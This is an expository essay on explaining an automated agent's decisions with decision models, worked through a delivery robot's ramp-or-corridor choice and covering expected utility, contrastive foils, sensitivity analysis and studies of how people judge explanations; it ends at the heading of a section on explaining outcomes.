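# Explaining an automated agent's decisions with a decision model

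## Decision models and the two kinds of why-question

An automated agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions in response. Examples include delivery robots, programs that divide an advertising budget between channels, and programs that pick a treatment for the next patient in a clinical trial. People who work with such agents, or are affected by their actions, often want to know why an agent acted as it did. Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to give them answers.

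A decision model is one tool for explaining an automated agent's choices. It describes a choice with five elements: the options the agent could take, the information it had, a causal model that gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given option, preferences over the outcomes, and a rule for choosing. These elements come from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, which dates from the mid-twentieth century. Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, observes that many applications use them only to find a good decision, not to explain it. They can also be used to explain the decision, because people who ask about a choice usually want to know what else the agent could have done and what it stood to gain or lose.

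Someone who asks "why" may want to know why the agent chose an option (a why-decision question) or why a particular result followed (a why-outcome question). A sensible choice can turn out badly and a reckless one well, so a good explanation of the choice may not explain the result.

### A robot, a ramp and a corridor

A delivery robot has to take a parcel across a building. It can use a ramp, which is fast but dangerous when the floor is slippery, or a corridor, which is slow and safe. Before the robot sets off, a camera checks the floor and reports either "wet" or "dry". This morning it reports "wet", and the robot takes the corridor. The numbers that follow are invented, and they specify every part of a decision model.

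1. The choice set holds the options the agent can take at the moment of decision. Here there are two, the ramp and the corridor.
2. The information is what the agent has to go on. The robot has the camera's report and some background figures. The floor is slippery with probability 0.1. The camera reports "wet" with probability 0.9 if the floor is slippery and 0.2 if it is not.
3. The causal model gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given option. On the ramp the robot falls with probability 0.3 if the floor is slippery and 0.01 if it is not; if it stays upright, it arrives early. In the corridor it never falls and always arrives late.
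4. The preferences take the form of utilities, numbers that represent the strength of a preference for an outcome. Arriving early has utility 10, arriving late 7, and a fall −20.
5. The rule for choosing is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the standard rule is:

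choose the d in D that maximises EU(d) = Σₒ P(o | do(d), e) × u(o)

D is the choice set and d is any one option in it. The letter o stands for a possible outcome, and Σₒ means adding up what follows over all the outcomes (early, late, fall). The letter e stands for the evidence, which is everything the agent has observed by the time it chooses, and the vertical bar means "given". So P(o | do(d), e) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes option d, given the evidence. The utility of that outcome is u(o), and EU(d) is the expected utility of option d. The "do" needs more explanation, which will be easier with the numbers.

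The calculation starts with the floor's condition, which the robot cannot observe directly. The camera can report "wet" either because it detects a slippery floor or because it raises a false alarm when the floor is fine.

P(wet) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27

Only the 0.09 comes from slippery floors, so the probability that the floor is slippery, given the report, is:

P(slippery | wet) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

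The report has raised the probability from one in ten to one in three. The floor is still more likely than not to be fine, because slippery floors are rare and false alarms are not. The next step is the chance of a fall on the ramp, averaged over both states of the floor:

P(fall | do(ramp), wet) = 1/3 × 0.3 + 2/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.107

That leaves a probability of about 0.893 for arriving early, and the two expected utilities follow.

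EU(ramp) = 0.893 × 10 + 0.107 × (−20) ≈ 8.93 − 2.13 = 6.8

EU(corridor) = 1 × 7 = 7

The corridor's expected utility is only 0.2 higher than the ramp's, because the ramp would have got the parcel there early nearly nine times out of ten. The corridor is still the better choice because a fall is much worse than a delay. Compared with arriving early, arriving late lowers the robot's utility by 3 units and falling lowers it by 30.

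### What do(d) and u(o) mean

The notation do(d), which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks the difference between bringing something about and merely finding that it happened. Suppose the robot has followed its rule for a year, taking the ramp only after "dry" reports, when the probability of a fall is about 0.014. Its log will show roughly 14 falls per thousand ramp runs. This figure is P(fall | ramp), the frequency of falls among the runs that happened to use the ramp. If the robot were sent up the ramp every morning, whatever the camera reported, it would fall more often, about 39 times per thousand runs. After a "wet" report, the figure is 107 per thousand, which has to come from the causal model because the log contains no ramp runs after "wet" reports.

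Heckerman (2023), in *Heckerthoughts*, describes this kind of intervention as forcing a variable to take a value regardless of what normally determines it. The camera report normally determines the robot's route, and do(ramp) cuts that link. Not every link in a decision model has to be causal, though. In Heckerman's example, a host who checks the weather forecast before deciding whether to hold a party outdoors needs to know how well the forecast predicts the weather, but not what produces either. The link between the camera report and the floor doesn't have to be causal either. The link from route to fall does, because the robot chooses the route for its effects.

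Real actions usually have side effects that the notation leaves out. Heckerman gives the example of a man who wishes to be rich and a genie who grants the wish by killing the man's aunt, so that he inherits her money. The genie gives him the bank balance he wanted but also changes something he never mentioned. A decision model covers only the consequences that someone put into it, so the calculation above would not account for the corridor route blocking a fire door.

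The scale of the utilities is arbitrary, since multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the choice. Their relative spacing has a meaning, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It determines which gamble between the best outcome (arriving early) and the worst (a fall) is exactly as good as the middle outcome (arriving late) for certain. With the robot's numbers, that gamble gives a 0.9 chance of arriving early and a 0.1 chance of falling, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. A utility of 7 for lateness therefore means that a one-in-ten chance of a fall is the most that is worth risking in order to be early. This morning the chance was 0.107, slightly above that limit.

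Von Neumann and Morgenstern also gave a reason for maximising expected utility. In the version Heckerman presents, anyone who accepts five conditions must choose as if maximising expected utility. First, preferences are consistent, so anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Second, a break-even gamble like the one above always exists. Third, equally good things can replace one another. Fourth, a gamble whose prizes are further gambles is worth the same as the single gamble it reduces to. Fifth, a higher chance of the better outcome is preferable to a lower one.

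Heckerman grants that people often violate these conditions, which describe how one should choose. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) lists the simplifying assumptions of the classical theory, among them unbounded processing capacity, perfect knowledge and perfect recall, and judges the resulting models elegant but poor as models of human reasoning. This matters less for a robot whose program computes the formula, since the program fits the theory by construction. The doubts about such a robot concern its numbers, particularly its utilities, which an observer cannot see.

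### One form, many models

The robot's problem is about as small as a decision problem can be, but the same five parts can also describe much larger problems. Cox lists model classes in rough order of generality, and the main ones differ mostly in how they specify those parts.

| Model class | Causal model | Preferences | How the choice comes about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | Branches for chance events, with a probability on each | A utility at the end of every path | Direct comparison of expected utilities |
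| Influence diagram | A network of variables, each with probabilities that depend on its neighbours upstream | A single utility node, fed by the variables that matter | An algorithm that maximises expected utility |
| Markov decision process (MDP) | Probabilities of the next state and reward, given the present state and action | Rewards added up or averaged over time, often with later ones discounted | Exact optimisation, for instance by dynamic programming |
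| Partially observable MDP | The same, plus the probability of each observation in each hidden state | As in an MDP | Exact optimisation in some cases, heuristic search in many |
| Reinforcement learning | Unknown or uncertain at first; the agent learns from trial and error | Rewards received along the way | A balance between the best policy so far and exploration |

An MDP is a model of repeated decisions, and its solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent cannot see the state and must infer it from signals. The robot already faces a one-step version of this problem, with the floor's slipperiness as the hidden state and the camera as the signal.

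The last column of the table affects what counts as a true explanation. If an agent has optimised exactly, it chose an option because no other option in the choice set has a higher expected utility. Many problems are too large to optimise exactly. Some partially observable MDPs with no time limit are undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine in general whether a policy with the required properties exists. Agents then use heuristics such as Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures and keeps the best plan it finds. In that case, the true explanation is the weaker claim that the agent's search had found nothing better by the time it had to act.

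An agent that is still learning also explores, choosing actions partly for what they will reveal. One common method, Thompson sampling, picks each option with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best one. If the delivery robot used this method and put the chance that the ramp was best at 40 per cent, it would take the ramp on 40 per cent of such mornings. The need to learn and a random draw could explain why it took the ramp today rather than the corridor, but nothing about today's floor would explain that choice.

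Learning can also enlarge the choice set. Cox points out that an agent may acquire new skills, so explaining what it did includes saying what it knew how to do at the time. For example, a robot that has never learned to open doors has fewer routes to choose from.

The phrase "generalized decision model" seems to have no single standard definition. Cox comes closest in substance, requiring any explanation of a decision to cover the causal model, the preferences and the choice set. Other general schemes use different components. The pattern in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026), for example, combines a model of the system's behaviour, a belief (the background knowledge about the situation) and a target (the phenomenon that puzzles someone). An explanation is any information that, added to that person's beliefs, makes the phenomenon follow. The model can be a Markov chain or an ontology,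 and the pattern doesn't require options or preferences. It therefore covers a burnt-out motor as easily as a choice of route, but it has no special place for the alternatives the agent passed over, which are what make its action a choice.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) warns that planning and learning algorithms make different information available, so one mechanism of explanation may not work for all of them. A shared form of explanation makes clear what information to look for in each agent, but some agents will not contain it.

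### Choices, results and predictions

In the delivery example, the parcel arrived late, and someone then checked the ramp and found it dry. The parcel was late because the corridor is long and a false alarm from the camera sent the robot there. The robot took the corridor because the camera reported "wet", which made the risk of a fall slightly outweigh the value of arriving early. The first explanation is a why-outcome answer, which can include anything learned later, such as the fact that the ramp was dry. The robot didn't have that fact when it chose, so it can't be part of the second explanation, a why-decision answer, which can use no evidence beyond e.

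Ram (1990) drew a similar distinction in *Decision Models*, before explainable AI had its name. The paper described AQUA, a program that read newspaper stories about terrorism in the Middle East and built explanations of the events in them. Ram separated physical explanations, such as how a car can blow up a building, from volitional ones, which link people's actions to their goals and beliefs. A decision model, in Ram's terms, was a detailed volitional explanation. It set out the goals a person considered, their order of priority, the outcomes the person expected and the resulting decision. It also recorded whether the person chose freely, was induced by someone else or was physically forced to act.

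Ram's models resemble the modern form in that expected outcomes correspond to the causal model and ordered goals to the preferences. But they contained no probabilities or sums, and AQUA retrieved them from memory as stock patterns and fitted them to the story at hand. They also explained the actions of human characters in the news, and applying the idea to a machine's own choices is a further step. Still, they are an early case, under the same name, of explaining a planner's action through a structured account of what went into the decision.

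The philosopher Daniel Dennett divides "why" questions in much the same way, into "how come?" and "what for?". In his examples, which *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) repeats, planets are spherical because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are spherical because their designers had a reason to make them so. A why-decision question is a "what for?" question. A why-outcome question is usually a "how come?" question, though the causes of an outcome may include somebody's decision.

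Both differ from the question that most work in explainable AI has addressed, which is why a system made a particular prediction, such as why the camera's software labelled the floor "wet". An answer might point to a patch of glare in the image. It would involve no options or preferences, and it need not involve causes in the world. Cox illustrates the difference with a dataset on the heights of parents and their grown children. Statistically, the father's height "explains" about 7.5 per cent of the variation in the children's. That helps with prediction, but it would also be true if only the mother's height had any effect and tall men tended to marry tall women. An agent that acts on the world needs to know what its action would change, and so does anyone who wants to understand the action.

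Methods for explaining predictions therefore explain less about an agent's decisions than they seem to. Feature attribution, for instance, scores how much each input contributed to a program's output. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that, when applied to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, feature attribution may reveal which features influenced an action but does not clarify how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For the delivery robot, attribution would correctly single out the camera report but leave out the fall that the robot was avoiding.

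One risk of a decision model is that it can make a choice look good without describing how the agent made it. Miller distinguishes a justification, which is an account of why a decision is good, from an explanation of the actual decision-making process. If a robot's program runs the calculation above, the calculation both justifies and explains the choice. If the robot instead follows a fixed rule ("wet" means corridor), the calculation still justifies the choice, but it is not a faithful explanation because it doesn't identify what produced the decision.

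### Fact and foil

The question "Why did the robot take the corridor?" is incomplete because it leaves out what the person asking expected instead. That may have been for the robot to take the ramp, wait for the floor to dry, or leave the job to another robot. Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences, reports that philosophers and psychologists have found such questions to be normal. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil.

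Whether a reply answers a why-question depends on the foil. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason for that too. Ram had encountered the same problem without using this vocabulary. One of AQUA's stories concerned a teenage girl who drove a car bomb into a military post, killing herself. "To destroy the base" is a true and causally relevant answer to why she went, but it doesn't address the reader's puzzle, which was why she would go on a mission that meant her own death.

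Miller distinguishes a foil from a counterfactual. A foil is an alternative to the thing that needs explaining, such as the ramp in place of the corridor. A counterfactual in the causal sense states whether the corridor would still have been the result if a possible cause, such as the camera report, had been different. A good answer often uses both, by identifying the change in the causes that would have produced the foil instead. This fits a wider view in philosophy that to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) take this view as their inspiration in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*.

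Lipton argued that explaining a fact against a foil is generally easier than explaining it outright, because only the differences between the two matter. The bare question "why P rather than not P?" is no easier, since a full answer would have to list every cause of P. Miller reports an objection from Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some questions are about plain facts and have no foil. A curious person may simply want to know how a thing fits into the world, which requires an unbroken causal chain. They associate contrastive questions with surprise. Most questions put to a delivery robot probably start from surprise, so the objection has limited relevance here, but an accident investigator might well want the whole chain.

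In a decision model, the foils for a why-decision question are the other options in the choice set. The answer to "Why the corridor rather than the ramp?" is that the corridor has an expected utility of 7 and the ramp 6.8. The answer to "Why the corridor rather than the lift?" is that the lift was never among the robot's options, so no comparison took place. Garlan (2021), in *Model Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, lists the reasonable alternatives and the grounds for rejecting them among the things an explanation should contain. For a why-outcome question, the foils are other results. If the robot arrived late, they might include arriving early or lying at the foot of the ramp with a broken wheel.

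The numbers themselves make a poor explanation. One of Miller's main findings is that people are less satisfied by references to probabilities than by references to causes. Few people who ask about the corridor will be satisfied to hear that 7 is more than 6.8, even though the robot made its choice by comparing those numbers.

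## Answering why a decision was taken

When someone asks why the agent chose the corridor, a useful answer names a fact about the morning that the person can check and that made the corridor's expected utility higher than the ramp's. Finding such a fact takes four steps.

1. Fix the foil and confirm that it was in the choice set.
2. Compute the expected utilities of the chosen option and the foil, using only what the agent had observed when it chose.
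3. Change the inputs one at a time, recompute both figures, and note which changes reverse the choice.
4. From those inputs, pick one that a person can observe, and state the answer in terms of it.

Suppose the foil is the ramp, so that the figures to compare are 7 and 6.8. The obvious input to change is the camera report. The camera reports "dry" with probability 0.1 if the floor is slippery and 0.8 if it is fine, so a "dry" report would have led to these figures:

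P(slippery | dry) = (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.01 / 0.73 ≈ 0.014

P(fall | do(ramp), dry) ≈ 0.014 × 0.3 + 0.986 × 0.01 ≈ 0.014

EU(ramp) ≈ 0.986 × 10 + 0.014 × (−20) ≈ 9.58

The corridor stays at 7, so the choice reverses. The robot took the corridor because the camera reported a wet floor, and would have taken the ramp if the camera had reported a dry one. Anyone with access to the log can check the report, and an engineer can check its effect on the choice by replaying the decision with the report changed.

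"Because the floor was wet" would be shorter but false, since the ramp turned out to be dry.

### How close the choice was

Changing other inputs could also have reversed the choice. If the robot's designers had counted a fall as −18 instead of −20, the ramp would have scored about 8.93 − 1.92 = 7.01 and won by 0.01. Changing the rest of the model's inputs one at a time gives the following turning points.

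| Input | Value in the model | The ramp wins if the value is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera report | "wet" | "dry" |
| Probability that the floor is slippery, before any report | 0.1 | below 0.091 |
| Probability of a false alarm | 0.2 | above 0.222 |
| Probability of a fall on a slippery ramp | 0.3 | below 0.28 |
| Utility of a fall | −20 | above −18.1 |
| Utility of arriving late | 7 | below 6.8 |
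| Utility of arriving early | 10 | above 10.2 |

All the numerical inputs are within about a tenth of their turning points, so any of them could feature in a true answer. The camera report is usually the best one to give because it distinguishes this morning from an ordinary one. The utilities and error rates were the same yesterday, when the robot took the ramp. A fleet manager who already knows about the report and thinks the robots are too timid wants to know why a "wet" report led the robot to take the corridor. The useful answer for the manager is the weight that the designers put on a fall.

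The table also shows that the two options were almost level. The short answer, "The camera reported a wet floor", leaves this out and makes the decision sound less close than it was. Someone deciding whether to change the robot's settings should hear both.

Changing one input at a time can miss a reason. Suppose a caretaker had also radioed in a warning about the floor, and either warning was enough to keep the robot off the ramp. Changing only the camera report or removing only the caretaker's message would not change the choice, even though the warnings explain it. Such cases require changing several inputs at once, or using the formal tests of actual causation that philosophers and computer scientists have developed for outcomes. The search also grows with the size of the problem, and a policy that governs thousands of steps needs a minimal explanation, which is the smallest sufficient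 set of reasons.

### What an explanation of a decision has to contain

According to Cox, explaining a decision requires a causal model, preferences and a choice set, and the robot's case shows why each is necessary. We need the causal model to work out what would have happened on the ramp, the preferences to explain why a fall is worse than a delay, and the choice set to know whether the robot could have waited for the floor to dry.

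Cox deliberately leaves the algorithm that finds the best option off the list. Such algorithms are likely to be inscrutable to many users, and human decision analysts have for decades earned their clients' trust without explaining them. Analysts make sure that the client understands and accepts the inputs, and leave the solving to software. Cox instead proposes a deviation test, which involves simulating alternatives to the recommendation in a trusted causal model and showing that they do worse. If the algorithm optimises exactly, no alternative can do better, but if it relies on a heuristic, the test can show at most that improvements are hard to find.

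Cox illustrates this with a company deciding how to divide a fixed advertising budget. The data record sales to customers who received different amounts of advertising on Facebook, on YouTube and in newspapers. Four algorithms that look for dependencies in data all found that sales depended on Facebook and YouTube advertising but not on newspaper advertising. In the fitted model, advertising on either Facebook or YouTube raised sales most when there was already a lot on the other.

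On a chart with YouTube spending on one axis and Facebook spending on the other, the ways to split the full budget form a straight line, which is the choice set. The causal model appears as contours, each joining the combinations that produce the same expected sales. The preference is for higher sales. The best split is the point where the budget line touches the highest contour it reaches. There, an extra dollar would bring in the same additional sales in either channel. The agent recommends this split because moving along the line in either direction would lower expected sales.

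No one needs to know how the software found that point. The chart also shows how the recommendation should change when conditions change. If YouTube raises its prices, the budget line tilts and touches a contour at a different point. The company then has a new recommendation, and a reason for it, before it has any data from the new conditions. This works only if the contours describe what advertising causes. If the company had aimed its YouTube advertising at people who were going to buy anyway, the contours would overstate its effect, and the deviation test would not reveal the error because the simulations use the same contours.

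Even with good data, the contours are estimates. Cox drew them with two statistical methods and got somewhat different shapes, and therefore somewhat different recommendations. For this reason, Cox wants an advisory system to disclose whether its recommendation comes from full optimisation, heuristic search or exploration, and whether anyone has validated the causal model. If the model is uncertain, the system should also disclose how uncertain the best recommendation is. If it used a heuristic, it should where possible give a bound on regret, the expected shortfall from the best policy.

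The delivery robot example shows that the deviation test can mislead when two options are nearly equal and only a few deviations are simulated. Suppose an engineer simulates 1,000 ramp runs after "wet" reports. About 107 falls are expected, and the corridor looks better only if there are more than 100. In nearly a quarter of such batches, chance will put the number below 100, and the ramp will wrongly look like the better choice. With 10,000 runs, the risk of this error drops below 2 per cent.

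### A good choice and the process behind it

The deviation test supplies a justification, in the form of evidence that the corridor was the better choice. The robot with a fixed rule ("wet" means corridor) would also pass the test, as would a robot that copies a human porter's habits or one that picked a route at random and was lucky. Cox is mainly concerned with people deciding whether to accept a recommendation, who may need only a justification. But an investigator who wants to know what the robot will do next needs to know what produced the choice.

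An answer that claims more about an agent's reasoning has to pass more tests. If we replay the morning with a "dry" report, both robots switch to the ramp, so this test doesn't distinguish the calculating robot from the one with the fixed rule. If we instead keep the "wet" report and change the penalty for a fall to −18, the calculating robot takes the ramp, while the other stays in the corridor because its rule doesn't use the penalty. "The camera reported a wet floor" is therefore a faithful explanation for both robots, but "The risk of a fall outweighed the delay" is faithful only for the calculating robot.

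Cox's requirement to disclose whether a recommendation came from optimisation, heuristic search or exploration only partly explains the decision, because it identifies the kind of process but not how the process arrived at this choice. In *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, Fan and Toni (2022) treat the two levels of detail as separate explanations for different audiences. In their example, a financial adviser recommends bonds over shares, unit trusts and real estate. A lean explanation gives only the building blocks of the decision, in this case that bonds meet the client's goals of stability and low risk. An argumentative explanation also presents the reasoning, as a dispute between two imaginary players. One proposes bonds, the other questions whether bonds meet each goal, and the first replies until no objection is left.

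The difference matters because several rules for choosing can support the same lean explanation. One rule that Fan and Toni study accepts only options that meet every goal. A weaker rule accepts any option that meets all the goals that any option can meet. Bonds pass both, so the lean explanation doesn't show which rule the adviser used, even though the two rules would give different results if no investment met every goal. The argumentative version does show the rule. However, Fan and Toni derive this version from the decision criterion, not from a trace of the program as it ran. It is faithful if the agent applies that criterion, which somebody has to establish independently.

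### When a reason does not explain

Tarek Besold and Sara Uckelman raise a different objection in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*. They argue that giving a true reason or cause is not enough to explain something, because whether it explains anything depends on the listener. They give the example of a red car. It reflects light with wavelengths between roughly 625 and 740 nanometres, somebody painted it red, its owner's favourite colour is red, or the dealer had no cars in other colours. These may all be reasons why the car is red, but the first suits a physics lesson and is useless to a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red.

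Besold and Uckelman hold that a reason becomes a practical explanation when it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They point out that earlier models of the atom explained a great deal even though later ones replaced them. They are arguing against the view, which they find in the philosopher Robert Nozick, that explanation is a fixed relation between truths, whoever is asking. A bank that tells an applicant that the algorithm's output was "no" has given a reason for refusing the loan, but not one the applicant can act on.

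From this they derive four desiderata for explanations by automated systems.

- **Communicative effectiveness:** users can understand the explanation and its consequences well enough to adapt how they deal with the system.
- **Sufficient accuracy:** the explanation is accurate enough for the context and the user, even if some detail has gone to make it easier to follow.
- **Sufficient truth:** the explanation is true enough, though not necessarily perfectly true.
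- **Epistemic satisfaction:** users feel that their search for an explanation is over.

Besold and Uckelman regard each of these as necessary and the four together as sufficient. They conclude that no single answer from a system can be guaranteed to explain its decision to everybody.

A defender of decision models can accept that conclusion. A decision model contains many possible answers, and the foil and the hearer's knowledge determine which one to give. A cleaner who asks about the corridor can be told about the camera report and can then check the floor. The fleet manager needs to know the penalty for a fall, which a manager can change. An engineer responsible for the camera will care most about the false-alarm rate, since the ramp would have been chosen if that rate had been above 0.222. Because these answers all come from one model, they cannot contradict each other.

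The model also helps answer how much truth an explanation needs, a question that Besold and Uckelman set aside. A reasonable standard is that a simplified answer should still let the hearer correctly predict what the robot would do in other circumstances. "The ramp looked too risky" meets this standard because it correctly suggests that the robot would use the ramp if the risk looked smaller. "The ramp was closed" might satisfy the cleaner just as well, but it would lead to wrong predictions on the next dry morning.

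Epistemic satisfaction is harder to defend as a requirement, because a stubborn listener could turn a clear and accurate account into a non-explanation by refusing to be satisfied. It seems better to treat satisfaction as an unreliable sign that an explanation has worked, since a falsehood can also satisfy people. The rest of the objection is still substantial, because choosing the right answer for a listener requires knowledge of that listener, and a decision model contains only the agent's side.

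### Beliefs, desires and valuings

People rarely explain their own actions with probabilities and utilities. Research by the psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that they use beliefs, desires and valuings (preferences for one thing over another). *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) generates explanations of this kind automatically. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs with explicit goals, a set of plans for achieving each goal, and conditions that determine when each plan is available. The goals and plans form a tree, and the explanation comes from the branches the agent did and did not follow.

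Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. The coffee in Ann's office is free and decent, but Ann has to be there. The shop's coffee is good but expensive. When Ann is out, the agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to why it picked up its own card has six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

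The answer to "Why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has only two parts: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it. Winikoff leaves out any goal that the foil would have served equally well, so the answer no longer mentions wanting kitchen coffee. He also leaves out conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the person would have asked about an earlier action if it had been surprising. The answer keeps only what bears on the point in the tree where the two courses of action divide. If the person names no foil, the program works out all the possible ones and keeps every part relevant to at least one of them.

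To test how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive version stayed roughly constant, however long the full one was.

For the delivery robot, the filter removes the desire to deliver the parcel, since both routes satisfy it. It leaves the belief that the camera reported "wet" and a valuing of the corridor over the ramp in that situation. This answer is close to the one from the four-step procedure and sounds more natural, but the valuing only restates the choice. The basic method records that the agent preferred one available option to another, and giving finer reasons for the preference requires adding information to the tree. A decision model breaks the same preference down into the chance of a fall, how bad a fall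 would be and how bad a delay would be, and someone can question any of these.

### Do contrastive answers help?

Winikoff also tested the explanations in an online survey about two systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants were randomly assigned to see full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Of the 161 respondents, 30 failed at least one attention check and another 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 for analysis, or about 35 in each group.

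| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Which explanation do people prefer? | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Do contrastive explanations seem better in quality or level of detail? | No significant difference in any scenario |
| Do they produce more trust than full ones? | Yes for both systems: medians of 3.5 against 3.0 (pancakes) and 3.67 against 3.17 (drone) on a five-point scale |
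| Do people feel that they understand the system better than with full ones? | In one scenario of six |
| Are people more confident than with full ones that the system acted correctly? | In two scenarios of six |
| Does any explanation produce more trust than none? | No significant difference |

Most surprisingly, in two scenarios people who saw no explanations were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read full explanations. Winikoff speculates that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust.

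The case for contrastive answers is therefore moderate. The difference in trust is fairly clear for the pancake robot (p = 0.009) but marginal for the drone (p = 0.042), and some of the results for single scenarios are also marginal. With this many comparisons, a few marginal results are likely to occur by chance. Trust is also an ambiguous measure of success. More trust is good if the system deserves it, as Winikoff believes these two do, but a persuasive explanation might also raise trust in a bad system.

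In one scenario where people preferred the full version, the pancake robot had used a spatula, and the foil for the contrastive explanation was tossing the pancake in the air. The filter had therefore removed the fact that the pancake was ready to flip, which may have been what people wanted to know. Winikoff concludes that the foil has to match the user's expectation, and suggests letting users state the foil themselves. This advice still seems sound, and it supports identifying the foil first in the procedure.

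### How people explain a car's behaviour

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports how people explain a car's behavior when they aren't given a format. In the study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic seen from above and explained what a blue car did. Each person saw seven of 14 scenarios, such as a car braking sharply when a ball rolls into the road. Four prompts asked for a description of the car's actions, the reason it took these actions over others to reach its goal (a teleological explanation, which refers to purposes), the influences on it (a mechanistic explanation), and changes to the scene that would make it act differently (a counterfactual explanation). Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable responses to the last three prompts.

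The raters judged teleological and mechanistic explanations slightly better than counterfactual ones. The best predictor of a high rating was how strongly an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt had produced it. Phrases that express a purpose, such as "in order to" or "wait to", appeared in 38 per cent of the plain descriptions, even though no one had asked for purposes.

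This seems to count against the four-step procedure, which ends in a counterfactual about the camera report. Earlier experiments had favoured counterfactuals, but with much simpler systems, such as a program that decides whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Gyevnar and colleagues helpfully distinguish two kinds of counterfactual. The first changes the cause of the action and leaves out its purpose, as in "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped." The second makes the purpose obvious by changing the action itself, as in "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians." They asked only for the first kind in their counterfactual prompt.

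A decision model can show what would follow from changing either the cause of a decision or the action taken. If the delivery robot's camera had reported a dry floor, the robot would have taken the ramp. If it had taken the ramp despite the wet-floor report, it would have had about a one in nine chance of falling. The study suggests that an answer should include the risk of the other action as well as the cause: the robot took the corridor because the camera had reported a wet floor, and a fall on the ramp was likely enough to avoid.

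The researchers also told half of the explanation writers that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was "a car". This made no difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters saw. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people readily speak of machines as having beliefs and desires. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only the writers were in different conditions, and the raters' questions always called the car self-driving.

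A more basic limit is that the blue car was an animation, so even a satisfying explanation had no decision process to describe faithfully. The study is good evidence about the form of explanation people like. Their preference for explanations that give a purpose is also a reason for care, because a system could easily produce a purpose that played no part in its choice.

### Measuring an explanation by the decisions it improves

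Ratings of trust and satisfaction leave open whether an explanation does its receiver any good. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to measure that directly, by treating the explanation as information for a decision that the receiver has to make. Its behavioural value is the improvement in that decision:

Δ = E[u(a, s) | with explanation] − E[u(a, s) | without explanation]

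Here a is the receiver's action, s is the true state of the world, and u(a, s) is the utility of that action in that state. E is the average over many decisions. Researchers can estimate the difference, which can be negative, by randomly giving the explanation to some people and withholding it from others.

Suppose a dispatcher sees the delivery robot heading for the corridor, can overrule it, and assigns the same utilities to the outcomes as its decision model does. Without an explanation, the dispatcher leaves the robot alone, for an expected utility of 7. If told that the camera reported a wet floor, the dispatcher goes to look. Two times in three the floor is fine, and the dispatcher sends the robot by the ramp, for an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7. One time in three the floor is slippery, and the robot stays in the corridor, for an expected utility of 7.

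Δ = (2/3 × 9.7 + 1/3 × 7) − 7 = 8.8 − 7 = 1.8

The explanation is worth 1.8 units, minus the effort of looking at the floor. "The corridor had the higher expected utility" is also true, but it gives the dispatcher nothing to check, so it is worth nothing by this measure. The explanation about the camera would also be worth nothing to a dispatcher who always looks at the floor anyway.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of a receiver who reasons perfectly and already has all the information that went into it, because it adds nothing to what the receiver knows. Explanations can help real people because people overlook things in the information they have, or because they lack some of the information behind the explanation, as the dispatcher lacked the camera report.

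The researchers applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with the help of an AI's predictions. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 13). In a second experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and several kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by 2 points at most. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the explanations could add. People were poor at spotting deception unaided, but the explanations in the product review experiment contained little that people's own judgements had missed.

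The deception experiment also included a condition in which the highlighted words were random. Accuracy still rose by 7 points (interval 3 to 10), and the two intervals overlap. Random highlighting contains no information about how the AI reached its prediction, so an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Even when an explanation scores high on this measure, we still need to check that the stated reason drives the agent's choice, as was done by altering the penalty for a fall.

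## Answering why an outcome was observed

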